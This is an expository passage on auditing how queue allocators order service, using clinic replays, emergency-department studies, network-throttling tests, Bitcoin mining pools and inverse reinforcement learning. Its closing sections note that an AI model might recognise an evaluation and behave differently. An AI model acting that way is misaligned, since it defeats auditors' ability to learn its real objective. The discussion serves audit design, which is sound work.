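A replay runs the declared rule on the recorded arrivals to see what waits it would have produced. Suppose the walk-in clinic's rule is urgent patients first, then order of arrival, with one clinician who never interrupts a consultation. One morning's record looks like this:

| Patient | District | Need | Arrived | Consultation (minutes) | Recorded wait (minutes) | Wait in replay (minutes) |
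|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | West | Routine | 9:00 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | East | Routine | 9:04 | 10 | 46 | 16 |
| Cora | West | Routine | 9:08 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| Dev | East | Routine | 9:12 | 15 | 48 | 38 |
| Eve | West | Urgent | 9:25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Finn | West | Routine | 9:28 | 10 | 12 | 37 |

In both versions, Ada goes straight in and leaves at 9:20. Ben, Cora and Dev are then waiting, all with routine needs, so Ben is next under the declared rule. Eve has arrived by 9:30 and goes next because she is urgent. Cora, Dev and Finn follow in that order. The clinician actually took Cora after Ada, then Eve, Finn, Ben and Dev.

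Among routine patients, the recorded waits average 47 minutes for the east and 8 for the west. In the replay, they average 27 and 23. The declared rule therefore accounts for 4 minutes of the 39-minute gap, which arise because Ada happened to find the clinic empty. Departures from the rule account for the other 35. Someone who compared only the recorded averages would have blamed the clinician for all 39 minutes.

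Eve overtook Ben and Dev, as the rule required. The rule did not justify Cora overtaking Ben, or Finn overtaking Ben and Dev. In all three cases, a patient from the west passed one from the east. Multiplying each patient's wait by their consultation time and adding the results gives 1,470 in both versions, so the clinician was never idle while someone waited, and only the order differed.

Six patients are too few to establish a preference, since Ben may have been in the toilet at 9:20. But the same calculation works for 60,000 patients, and among that many, chance absences should not consistently favour the west.

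A replay assumes that consultations would have taken just as long in a different order. The auditor also needs to know which clinicians were on duty and to have a rule precise enough to run. If the rule is only "by clinical priority", which isn't precise enough, the auditor can run the replay a thousand times, breaking ties at random, and see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the recorded one. This allows for discretion, as long as the reasons for using it are unrelated to class.

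### Queue jumping at two US emergency departments

*Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care* (Sangal, Su and colleagues, 2023) gives the largest count of overtaking. It covers about 314,800 visits to two emergency departments of one academic medical centre between July 2017 and February 2020. Staff chose whom to call, so the study is evidence about human decisions, not AI.

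The usual rule was the most urgent triage level first, then order of arrival. The study calls any departure from it an unexplained queue jump. By this definition, 53.2% of patients received care in the right order, and 28.8% were passed over at least once. Someone at the same level who had arrived later overtook 24.8% of patients, and someone at a less urgent level overtook 14.2%. (Some patients experienced both.)

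The table gives the raw shares, then estimates adjusted for age, sex, triage level, crowding, staffing, time of arrival and other factors. A rate of 1.11 means 11% more overtakings than in the comparison group.

| Patients | Compared with | Passed over at least once | Adjusted rate of being passed over | Adjusted odds of going ahead of someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Private insurance | 32% against 31% | 1.11 | 0.81 |
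| Black | White | 30% against 25% | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Hispanic or Latino | White | 34% against 25% | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Spanish-speaking | English-speaking | 33% against 28% | 1.06 | – |

Spanish speakers had lower odds of going ahead of a sicker patient (odds ratio 0.90), but their odds of going ahead of a patient at the same triage level were not clearly different.

The adjusted gaps are modest. For Hispanic patients, the adjusted gap is much smaller than the raw one, although the two aren't directly comparable because one counts patients and the other counts overtakings. For Medicaid patients, adjustment made the gap larger. An auditor who used only raw shares could therefore have overstated or understated the gap.

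Sangal and colleagues note that insurance isn't known at triage, so a paired test that changed the insurance on a patient's file would probably have found no effect. The waiting records still showed a difference, because waiting times reflect the effect of anything associated with insurance. The researchers suggest that privileged patients may be readier to complain and that a family doctor may have phoned ahead for them, neither of which requires a nurse to prefer the privately insured.

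Unlike the language models that gave lower priority to frequent visitors, staff at these two departments don't seem to have penalized them. There, 27.5% of patients with at least four visits in the previous six months were passed over, against 29.1% of everyone else, though nobody has adjusted these figures for other differences.

The method's weak point is the triage score, which Sangal and colleagues assume is unbiased. If nurses tend to put sick Black patients at level 3 when they belong at level 2, every level 2 patient who goes ahead of them appears to do so legitimately, and the harm isn't counted. They conclude that the true disparities may be larger than their estimates. But the estimates could also be too high. Level 3 alone held 45% of visits, and those patients were certainly not all equally ill. If one group tends to be less ill within that level, good clinical judgement will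 produce overtaking that looks like favouritism. The records also don't show who got worse while waiting, or whose relatives pleaded with the staff.

Among the 10,634 most acute arrivals, the study found no significant link between social factors and being passed over. Sangal and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed protocols for strokes and trauma leave less room for bias. That is plausible, but this group is only about a thirtieth of the data, so the margins of error should be more than five times as wide as for the full dataset. Gaps of 5% to 11% would probably not have been statistically significant.

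### A list that staff can rearrange

A smaller study shows what an overtaking count can miss. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 93,728 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from July 2021 to June 2023. The median time from arrival until a doctor took the case was 31 minutes for both Black and Hispanic patients and 24 for white patients. It was 33 minutes for patients who preferred a language other than English and 25 for those who preferred English.

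After adjustment for age, sex and triage level, the differences shrank to 3.2 minutes for Black patients, 3.4 for Hispanic patients and 4.6 for the language group. The study did not adjust for symptoms, vital signs or other illnesses. Its adjusted estimates also do not account for the hour of arrival or how crowded the department was, so part of the remaining gap could come from when people arrived.

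This department had an unusually detailed declared rule. Its software listed patients in six groups, and doctors were to take them from the top. The first group, "triggers", was for emergencies such as a stroke or dangerously abnormal vital signs. The second was "priority assessments", which staff could call simply because a patient worried them, and the most recent call went to the top of that group. Third were patients at the most urgent triage levels whom nobody had taken within an hour, followed by patients in treatment rooms, those in the ambulance area and finally those in the waiting room.

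A doctor could follow this list perfectly even if a colleague had placed patients near the top because of worries about them. The odds of a priority assessment were 28% lower for Black patients than for white patients, 22% lower for Hispanic patients and 15% lower for people who preferred another language. For triggers, which depend on more objective criteria, the odds were 12% lower for Black patients, and there was no significant overall difference by language. The gaps were larger where staff had more discretion, although Carreras Tartak and colleagues acknowledge that Black patients may have been less ill on arrival.

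An auditor who compared the order of service with the list would find no overtaking here. A replay that kept the recorded priority assessments would also reproduce most of the gap, making it look like a result of the rule. The auditor would need to run a second replay without the discretionary calls. The difference between the two replays would measure how much those calls add to each class's wait, which is more useful for the hospital to know than whether doctors obeyed the list.

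The larger delays came after a doctor took the case. From then until the decision to admit, discharge or observe the patient, Black patients spent an adjusted 15.0 minutes longer than white patients, and Hispanic patients 21.3 minutes longer. An audit that measured only the wait for a doctor would have missed most of the extra time.

### Networks that disclose nothing

Hospitals have a triage scale and a log, but internet providers often disclose neither their priority rules nor their records. Researchers have developed tests that need only what a customer can observe. The evidence comes from network equipment, but the methods can apply to any queue that outsiders can join.

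*DiffProbe* (Kanuparthy and Dovrolis, 2010) proposed sending two streams of data through a provider at the same time and comparing their delays and losses. *Monitoring Network Neutrality* (Garrett, Setenareski and colleagues) explains the procedure. One stream copies recorded traffic from an internet phone service such as Skype. The other has packets of similar size but random content, addressed so that the provider is unlikely to recognise them as a phone call. Both streams start at the same rate. DiffProbe then speeds up the second until the link is full, because priority has no effect without a queue.

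To compare the delays, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the share of one stream's packets with delay x, and q(x) is the other stream's share. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, even if their means are equal.

DiffProbe can also distinguish strict priority from weighted sharing, in which each stream gets a guaranteed portion of the link. The two produce different patterns of delay because weighted sharing sometimes lets ordinary packets go ahead of favoured ones. Mean waits alone are a poor guide to the mechanism, as in the examples of the lottery and the fast-running clock, so it also helps to compare the whole distribution of delays.

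The method worked in simulations and on test networks whenever the link was full. It assumes the provider leaves the second stream alone. If the provider slows both equally, the test detects no difference.

Wehe, a phone app, has run such comparisons on a far larger scale. It sends recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube or Netflix between the phone and a test server, then sends it again with every 0 changed to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. The sizes and timing of the packets stay the same, but equipment that looks for "YouTube" no longer finds it. The developers avoided random bits because some providers treated those differently too. The app does the two runs in random order, in case the first affects the second.

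Wehe measures throughput, the amount of data that arrives per second, at least 100 times in each run. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large. The app reports a difference only if the test is significant, random subsamples of the data nearly always agree, average throughput differs by at least 10%, and a second pair of runs gives the same result.

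Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, pooled 1,045,413 of these tests from 126,249 users. They had enough data to judge 144 providers and found that 30 of them, in seven countries, limited the speed of particular services, including one that had falsely denied doing so. The results matched laboratory tests on the four largest US mobile networks.

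T-Mobile's limit took effect only after the first 7 megabytes or so of a Netflix video. Speeds reached 20 megabits per second at first and then dropped to 1.5, so a quick test would have missed the limit. Wehe also can't detect throttling by a provider that recognises a service by its internet address, because the test traffic comes from Wehe's own server.

It also cannot identify who is responsible, since the slowdown could happen anywhere between the server and the phone. *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by sending traffic from two servers at once, along routes that meet only inside the customer's own provider. If both streams hit the same bottleneck, it must be inside that provider's network. In tests on five mobile networks known to limit traffic, this method located the cause more than 89% of the time on four.

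### Bitcoin pools that favour their own payments

Bitcoin's queue is public, but no single allocator runs it. Payments wait until a miner includes them in a block, a batch of limited size that appears about every ten minutes. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their computing power, and the pool that wins the next block chooses what goes into it. Payments with the highest fee for their size customarily go first.

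Messias Peixoto Afonso (2023), in *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem*, tested whether mining pools follow the rule of ordering each block's payments by fee. Applying the rule to blocks from 2020 predicted payments' positions with an average error of 2.65% of the block's length. The pools therefore mostly followed the rule, but some payments were far out of place.

To find out whether a pool favours a given set of payments, the study counts the blocks that contain at least one of them. Call this number y. A pool with a share θ of all computing power wins about that share of blocks, so if everyone treats these payments alike, it should have produced about θy of the y blocks. If it produced x, the probability of doing so at least that often by chance is

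p = Σ C(y, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ʸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = x to k = y

where C(y, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of y. A pool with a 10% share should produce about two of 20 such blocks. It would produce six or more about 1% of the time.

Four of the ten largest pools included payments to or from their own accounts far more often than chance allows:

| Pool | Share of computing power | Blocks with its payments | Expected from the pool | Actually from the pool |
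|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2Pool | 17.5% | 839 | 147 | 466 |
| ViaBTC | 6.8% | 720 | 49 | 412 |
| 1THash & 58Coin | 6.1% | 201 | 12 | 39 |
| SlushPool | 3.8% | 1,343 | 50 | 214 |

ViaBTC also seemed to favour two of the others. It produced 140 of the 1,343 blocks with SlushPool's payments, where its share predicts 91.

The test doesn't show which pools are deviating. F2Pool would be overrepresented, with the same x and y, whether it rushed its own payments through or treated them normally while every other pool held them back. The study therefore looked at positions within blocks. In blocks that ViaBTC produced, its own payments stood on average 99% of a block's length nearer the front than their fees warranted. ViaBTC alone chose that order, so it can't be explained by other pools holding back ViaBTC's payments.

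The pool BTC.com sold faster processing for a private fee that did not appear in the public record. Anyone could look up whether a payment had used this service, so it was possible to check whether the service explained such promotions. Of 1,108 payments that were ahead of their expected position by at least 99% of a block, 65% had used it, compared with none of 1,000 randomly chosen payments. Comparing the order with the declared rule therefore led Messias Peixoto Afonso to a real hidden objective, revenue from private fees, although about a third of the suspicious cases remained unexplained.

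### What carries over to triage

Wehe's method of disguising traffic has no good equivalent in a hospital. Wehe can invert the bits of a video without changing anything else that affects its delivery, but a patient cannot hide their class while keeping the same symptoms, speech and manner. An actor posing as a patient in a crowded waiting room would also delay people who are ill.

AI services are much easier to test. An auditor could open a free and a paid account, send the same request from both at the same moment during busy hours, and compare the delays over a few thousand pairs. DiffProbe uses nearly the same design. The test requests should resemble ordinary ones, because the operator might otherwise recognise them and treat them well.

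A hospital that uses software to choose the next patient could run a copy of it offline on last month's arrivals, once as recorded and once with the class labels swapped. The test would not delay real patients, and it would include the effects of crowding, which a paired test of single files leaves out. It would still miss a preference that relies on other details, such as a postcode.

For triage by people, the nearest model may be NANO, another network tool that Garrett and colleagues describe. It uses records of ordinary use, without sending test traffic, to compare the same application across providers, and it compares only measurements taken under similar conditions, such as the same time of day. An auditor could likewise compare the gap between two classes at one hospital with the gap at similar hospitals when they are equally crowded. As with NANO, overlooking an important difference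 in conditions can lead the auditor to wrongly accuse or clear a hospital.

The binomial test suits any department where several doctors pick patients from one list. If a doctor takes 10% of all patients but only 4% of those who need an interpreter, the test can show that chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor would have to calculate the expected share for each shift, since that doctor may work when few such patients come in. Even then, the result wouldn't prove that the doctor avoids these patients, because colleagues who are keen to use their Spanish could produce the same figures by picking them first.

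### Thousands of records, few independent ones

Ordinary statistical tests assume that observations are independent, but waiting times are correlated. If one patient waits three hours, the next probably will too, because both are behind the same crowd. According to *Qualitative Properties and Bounds for the Serial Covariances of Waiting Times*, this correlation increases as service times get longer and arrivals get closer together.

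*Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* introduces a "relaxation time" to describe how quickly a queue recovers from a disturbance. For a clinic like the one in the earlier examples, the standard formula is

T = 1/(μ(1 − √ρ)²)

where μ is the number of patients the clinician can see per hour, here six. T is the time in which the slowest-fading part of a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its original size. It is 2 hours at a load of 0.5, 63 hours at 0.9 and almost ten weeks at 0.98.

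If the clinic runs day and night at a load of 0.9, it sees about 3,900 patients in a month. An auditor who treated their waits as independent would calculate a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of under 2 minutes for the mean wait. The true standard error is about 30 minutes, for a mean wait of 90 minutes. The 3,900 records estimate the mean only about as precisely as 11 independent ones would. A clinic that empties every evening is easier to audit, because the auditor can treat each day as one observation.

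The problem gets worse quickly near full load. *Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size* finds that the number of records needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the load. Raising the load from 0.9 to 0.98 therefore requires 25 times as many records. *Planning Queueing Simulations* provides formulas for estimating in advance how long a simulation must run, which an auditor could also use to decide how many months of records to request.

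An audit mainly measures the difference in waiting times between classes, and patients who arrive in the same hour face the same crowd. Suppose the clinic takes everyone in order of arrival and the classes arrive randomly mixed. If the auditor compares A patients in April with B patients in May, with each group as large as the clinic's full monthly intake, the standard error of the gap is about 43 minutes. Comparing the two classes within a single month cuts it to about 3 minutes, even with half as many patients in each. Pairing each A patient with a B patient who arrived immediately before or after cuts it to less than one minute, because the crowd affects both waits almost equally and cancels out.

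A shuffling test checks whether chance could explain the gap in waiting times between classes. The auditor groups patients by hour of arrival and need level, randomly reassigns the class labels within each group, and recalculates the gap. Repeating this several thousand times shows what gaps would arise if class did not affect the wait. The recorded waits stay the same, so correlation between them doesn't invalidate the test. If only 1% of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

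Comparing waiting times can show that a gap exists much sooner than it can show the gap's long-run size. If class A always goes first, class B's wait depends on how crowded the month is. The same rule could produce a gap of 80 minutes one month and 200 the next. A replay helps because it applies the declared rule to that month's actual arrivals.

Overtakings also come in clusters. A single decision to call a late arrival ahead of eight people adds eight overtakings to the record, and eight patients from the same district may have come in together. The auditor should shuffle or resample whole shifts, or count each call once.

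Testing many classes also creates false alarms. Messias Peixoto Afonso examined whether nine pools sped up or slowed down payments to scammers who had hijacked celebrities' Twitter accounts in July 2020. Two of the 18 results would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone should produce about one. The study used a stricter threshold of 0.1% and found no evidence that any pool treated the payments differently. But the payments appeared in only 53 blocks, so at that threshold seven of the nine pools could have refused every scam payment without failing the test.

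## Inferring the objective from the order of service

An audit may show that patients from the east wait longer than patients from the west with the same level of need, and that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause could still be a preference for the west, some other aim that happens to delay patients from the east, or sound clinical judgement.

### Gaps without a preference

Unmeasured need is the hardest alternative to rule out. Suppose everyone at the walk-in clinic has the same triage level and the load is 0.9, but the clinician first takes the patients who are visibly worse, and the record doesn't show who they are. If 40% of western patients and 20% of eastern patients are in this group, Cobham's formulas give a mean wait of 12 minutes for the group and 123 for everyone else. Western patients therefore wait 79 minutes on average and eastern patients 101, even though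 the clinician ignores where people live. At a load of 0.5, the same behaviour would produce a gap of about one minute instead of 22.

Arrival hours can also create a gap. If people from the east mostly come after work, when the clinic is full, they wait longer along with everyone else who comes then. Comparing patients who arrived in the same hour removes this effect.

Some patients also need more than a free clinician. A patient who needs an interpreter may have to wait for one while others are seen first, and the record will look as though the clinician passed that patient over. The clinician has done nothing wrong, but a hospital that hires too few interpreters has in effect decided to make these patients wait.

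Finally, a gap can appear only because the auditor has pooled several sites. Suppose two clinics both take everyone in order of arrival, but the southern one is busier:

| Clinic | A patients | Mean wait for A (minutes) | B patients | Mean wait for B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| South | 20 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Both together | 100 | 42 | 100 | 78 |

Neither clinic treats the classes differently, yet the classes differ by 36 minutes in the combined figures. Pooling can also hide a preference. If A waits 25 minutes and B waits 35 at the northern clinic, and A waits 80 and B waits 100 at the southern one, both clinics favour A. But if 80% of A patients use the southern clinic and 80% of B patients use the northern one, the combined averages are 69 minutes for A and 48 for B, which makes B look favoured.

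Comparing patients within each clinic is the right way to judge the clinicians, but not an owner who runs both clinics and chose to understaff the southern one. The owner's choice affects only the difference between the sites, which a within-clinic comparison leaves out.

### Modelling each choice

Discrete-choice estimation deals with several of these problems by studying choices instead of waits. Each time a clinician becomes free, the auditor lists everyone who is waiting and notes whom the clinician takes. The usual version, Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model of 1973, gives each waiting patient i a value Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of traits such as need level, time waited and class. The probability that the clinician chooses patient i is

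P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum covers everyone waiting. This is a lottery in which each patient holds exp(V) tickets.

The clinic in the replay example shows how the estimation works. At 9:20, Ben from the east had waited 16 minutes, Cora from the west 12, and Dev from the east 8. Suppose each minute of waiting adds 0.05 to a patient's value. With no preference between districts, they hold 2.23, 1.82 and 1.49 tickets, so Cora has a 33% chance of going next. If coming from the west triples a patient's tickets, her chance is 60%. The clinician took Cora, which is 1.8 times as probable under the second assumption as under the first. One call is weak evidence, but the estimation multiplies such probabilities over thousands of calls and finds the weights that make the whole record most probable.

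The model compares only people who were waiting at the same moment, so a class can't appear disfavoured just because it comes at busy hours or uses a busy site. Anything that adds the same amount to everyone's value cancels out. Crowding therefore matters only if it changes how much some other trait counts.

The method doesn't solve the problem of unmeasured need. In the clinic where the visibly worse patients go first, western patients would have better odds than eastern ones with the same recorded traits, and this would appear in the model as a weight on district.

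### Target waits in Vancouver

Ding, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, applied the method to more than 186,000 visits at the four largest emergency departments in the Vancouver area. A head nurse or administrator usually chose the next patient, so this study, like the other hospital studies in this section, is evidence about human decisions.

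The Canadian triage scale sets target waits, such as 15 minutes at level 2 and 30 minutes at level 3, but it doesn't specify an order. Staff departed from order of arrival 40% of the time within level 2 and 53% within level 3. When patients from both levels were waiting, they took someone from the less urgent level 57% of the time.

The study follows the cμ rule and models a patient's value as the cost of another minute's wait multiplied by the rate of treatment. The cost can change as the wait gets longer, and the researchers compared several cost curves. In all four departments, the best fit was a cost that rose steeply at first and then almost levelled off. The bend came after 8.5 to 18.4 minutes for level 2 patients and after 18.4 to 19.5 minutes for level 3 patients. In one department, each extra minute before the bend multiplied a level 2 patient's odds of going next by 1.35. After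 the bend, an extra hour raised the odds by only about 6%.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the targets may cause this. Once a patient's wait has passed the target, staff have less reason to hurry, so people who have already waited too long may wait even longer. The allocator imagined earlier, trained on the share of patients seen within four hours, would behave similarly. The departments attached no pay or penalties to the targets, but they had to report their results.

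The explanation is plausible but unproven. The bend for level 3 comes about 11 minutes before the target, and in one department the bends for the two levels are nearly identical, although one target is twice the other. The researchers propose repeating the analysis in departments without such targets, which would be a good test.

The study also tested whether staff favoured patients who would be quick to treat. In every department, the model that ignored expected treatment time fitted best, so staff seem to have considered the cost of waiting (the c in the cμ rule) but not the speed of treatment (the μ). For the last patient of a doctor's shift, staff were more likely to pick a less urgent, simpler case, perhaps so that the doctor could go home on time. Ding and colleagues excluded these choices, about 8% of the data, because they were studying normal behaviour. An auditor looking for undeclared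 aims should instead examine them separately.

To check for unmeasured need, the researchers modeled each patient as having a hidden bonus that stayed the same all day, and estimated how much these bonuses varied between patients. The estimates were close to zero, but the margins of error were wide enough to allow hidden differences that typically change a patient's odds by 20% to 30%. The results therefore don't rule out a modest class preference, or a modest difference in illness that looks like one.

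### Blocked beds in Calgary

Li, Sun and Hong (2021), in *Who Is Next*, started from a puzzling gap in waits at a large hospital in the Calgary area. Patients whom the hospital later admitted were presumably at least as ill as patients at the same triage level who went home. Yet at the lower levels of urgency, they waited longer to see a doctor:

| Triage level | Wait if later admitted (minutes) | Wait if sent home (minutes) | Hours in an emergency bed if admitted | Hours in an emergency bed if sent home |
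|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 99 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 127 | 115 | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 and 5 | 132 | 106 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

The last two columns suggest a reason. An admitted patient keeps a bed in the emergency department until one comes free on a ward, which can take many hours. When such patients fill too many beds, doctors have nowhere to treat anyone else, a problem known as blocking.

To test this explanation, the researchers modelled 83,189 choices made between August 2013 and July 2015. Staff couldn't be sure who would need admission, so the model used a prediction based on what they knew at triage. The model also included blocking, measured as the number of admitted patients still in emergency beds divided by the number of spare beds. Spare beds were those beyond what the doctors on duty could use.

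With no blocking, the odds of going next were about 1.5 times as high for a level 2 patient certain to need admission as for a similar patient certain to go home. At lower urgency, the likelihood of admission made no clear difference. When admitted patients filled half the spare beds, patients certain to need admission were less likely to go next. Their estimated odds were 0.7 times those of similar patients certain to go home at level 2, and about 0.2 times at level 3.

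Keeping beds free was a hidden objective in the sense used here, because it changed the order of service but does not appear in the triage scale. It is also easy to defend, since it can shorten waits. In a simulation based on the hospital's data, Li and colleagues compared order of arrival with a policy that favoured likely admissions when blocking was low and patients likely to go home when it was high. With one choice of thresholds, the policy cut the average wait by 10%, or about 10 minutes, and both groups waited less.

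The conservation law doesn't rule that out, because a doctor without a free bed may be idle while patients wait. Choosing patients who will soon free their beds lets the doctors do more work.

Other thresholds cut the average wait by as much as 15%, but made patients who needed admission wait longer. The study doesn't measure how those delays would affect the patients' health. A hospital that declared the policy could at least debate the trade-off with its doctors and patients.

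Staff might have made the same choices to reduce the average wait. Patients who go home need a bed for much less time, so choosing them means taking the shortest jobs first. Li and colleagues argue that staff with this motive should respond to a crowded waiting room, whereas the behaviour they found was a response to blocked beds. Crowding and blocked beds were almost uncorrelated at this hospital, which should make the motives easier to separate. However, their main model lets crowding change the weight on triage level but not the weight on likely admission, so it doesn't test the rival explanation directly. They accept that they can't rule it out and that staff, especially nurses, may have had both motives.

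The bed objective could also produce an unintended gap in waiting times between groups of patients. In the researchers' prediction model, being over 70 rather than 18 to 40 multiplied the odds of admission by about four, so older patients at level 3 may tend to wait longer on blocked days. An auditor who compared waits by age might suspect prejudice, but opening more ward beds would do more good than retraining the staff.

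### Unexpectedly busy days in England

*Disorderly Queues* (Francetic, Meacock and colleagues, 2024) examines whether staff in English emergency departments put some groups of patients further back in the queue when a department became busy. It uses data on over 10 million visits to 135 departments between April 2017 and March 2018.

For each patient, the study counts how many earlier arrivals were seen before her and, separately, how many later arrivals were. If three people are waiting when she arrives and staff see her before one of them, the first count is two. If staff never move a patient forward, her first count is high even when no later arrival is seen before her.

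Patients who come on busy days may differ from those who come on quiet days, so the researchers used only unexpected demand. They calculated each department's normal number of visits for each day of the week in each month, and treated any difference from that number as unexpected. The mix of patients was almost the same on unexpectedly quiet and unexpectedly busy days, as it should be if these differences were random.

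The table shows how a one-standard-deviation rise in unexpected demand affected the queue between first assessment and treatment, where the average wait was 64 minutes.

| Patients | Extra wait (minutes) | Extra earlier arrivals who stayed ahead | Extra later arrivals who went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.99 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Asian, difference from white | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.19 | −0.01 (not significant) |
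| Black, difference from white | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.21 | +0.03 (not significant) |

On busy days, Black and Asian patients had an average of about 0.2 more earlier arrivals ahead of them than white patients did, but their extra wait was not significantly different. An auditor who compared mean waits, or counted only later arrivals who jumped ahead, would have missed the difference in order. Francetic and colleagues interpret it as a failure to move these patients forward, and describe the effect as small.

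This may reflect unmeasured need rather than a preference. Using unexpected demand ensures that busy days don't change the mix of patients, but it doesn't remove a difference in need that is there every day. In the clinic where the clinician took visibly worse patients first, the honest gap between districts grew from one minute at a load of 0.5 to 22 minutes at 0.9. Unmeasured need would therefore also produce a gap that widens on busy days. The researchers adjusted for diagnosis, previous admissions and many other factors, and found similar patterns among patients with heart problems, stomach problems and fractures. But over a third of visits had no recorded diagnosis or one that staff couldn't classify, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured severity could still affect their results.

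Pooling the departments is another possible explanation. The statistical model allows each department its own usual level of waiting, but assumes that a busy day has the same effect on white patients everywhere. Suppose a busy day adds three people to the queue at a large department and one at a small department, and the large one has three times the staff. Everyone's wait then rises by the same number of minutes at both. If Black and Asian patients use large departments more often, they will have more people ahead of them on busy days but won't wait longer, as in the table. Allowing the effect of a busy day to differ between departments would test this.

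When the researchers divided departments into thirds by their share of Black or Asian patients, the effect appeared mainly in the middle third and was close to zero in the others. They suggest that staff who see many such patients are used to them, and that staff who see few may take extra care. The differences between the thirds were not statistically significant, so the explanation is tentative.

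The result for women is harder to explain by pooling, because men and women use much the same departments. Women waited about a minute and a half longer than men for treatment, and an unexpectedly busy day added another seven seconds to the gap. Both counts of people ahead of them also rose more than men's. These differences are statistically significant but tiny, and unmeasured differences in need could explain them.

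### Many objectives fit one order

Even a complete record of an allocator that never makes mistakes may not identify its objective. In the earlier cμ example, class A patients need 5 minutes of service and class B patients need 20, so an auditor who sees A go first every time learns only that A's cost weight is more than 5/20, or a quarter, of B's. The operator may value B's time three times as much as A's, value both equally, or value A's a hundred times as much. All three weightings produce the same order of service, and therefore the same waits, overtaking and replay. If the declared weights are 1 for A and 3 for B, no test will reveal a secret preference for A.

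Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may be consistent with one pattern of behaviour in a fixed environment. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and a reward that is the same whatever the agent does is consistent with any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

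The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that finding the exact reward is unnecessary if every plausible candidate leads to the same outcome. As long as consultations keep their present lengths, keeping the weights secret leaves nobody at the clinic worse off. The difference between candidates matters once conditions change, and it already matters to an auditor who has to decide whether the operator is honest.

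*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) derives a minimum error rate for such an auditor. Suppose an honest and a dishonest operator would leave identical records, and the auditor declines to decide in a share r of cases. The auditor is then equally likely to clear either operator, and equally likely to accuse either. The probabilities of clearing and accusing add up to 1 − r, so at least one of them is (1 − r)/2 or more. An auditor who abstains 20% of the time will therefore clear the dishonest operator at least 40% of the time or accuse the honest one at least 40% of the time.

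The strength of an allocator's preference is easier to infer when its choices are inconsistent. If a nurse picks A over B three times in four, we can estimate roughly how strong the preference is relative to everything else that affects the choice. A program that picks A every time reveals only that it prefers A. Discrete-choice estimation then gives no finite estimate of the weight on A, because a larger weight always fits the record slightly better. Ding and colleagues note the same problem for a department that always follows order of arrival.

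### Narrowing the range

An auditor can still rule out many objectives by observing the allocator under different conditions.

Variation in load helps an auditor tell candidate aims apart when they respond to it differently. When beds were blocked, staff in Calgary favoured patients who would go home. A fixed preference would have applied every day, but theirs appeared only under that pressure. Averaging quiet and busy days together would have obscured this aim. The auditor should look at whichever pressure the suspected aim concerns, such as blocked beds, the end of a shift or an approaching target.

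A change in the rules or the work can be even more informative. Suppose a new form makes class A consultations take 10 minutes instead of 5. The cμ rule now puts A first only if A's weight is more than half of B's, so an operator that really uses weights of 1 and 3 should start putting B first. If it does, the auditor knows A's weight is between a quarter and a half of B's. If A stays in front after the program has had time to learn the new lengths, the operator isn't using the declared weights. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves a related result for a family of control problems. Observing two agents that share a reward but face different dynamics, or discount the future differently, can be enough to determine the reward uniquely.

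Randomising ties helps test whether unmeasured need explains why western patients are taken first. When staff judge several patients to be equally urgent, the hospital could draw lots for a small share of those decisions. The auditor could then check whether the western patients in these draws later turned out to be sicker than the eastern ones. This comparison is unreliable in ordinary records because a longer wait may itself make patients sicker. In the draws, patients from both districts wait equally long on average, so a difference in later illness is much better evidence of a difference in need. If there is no difference, need is a poor explanation for taking western patients first in the other decisions.

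With access to the model, an auditor can narrow a range of possible values to a single number. In the cμ example, the auditor could run a copy of the scheduler with one patient from each class and gradually lengthen A's expected consultation until B goes first. With the declared weights of 1 and 3, the switch should happen at 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If it happens at 20 minutes, the scheduler weights the classes equally. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* uses a similar idea to find a model's threshold for referring patients to hospital.

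Language models rarely have weights as tidy as these, so an auditor may be left with a range of possible answers. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes estimating a distribution of plausible rewards for a language model and narrowing it in stages, instead of reporting a single best guess that may be overconfident. A queue auditor could similarly list the weights that fit the record, then choose the next test to rule out as many of them as possible.

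All of this assumes that the copy behaves like the installed system. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour may not be enough to identify a model's objective if the model can recognise an evaluation and act differently. The auditor should first check that the copy reproduces the order of service from real days, then mix the altered cases with ordinary ones so that the test is harder to recognise.

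## What waiting-time audits miss, and the records that would show it

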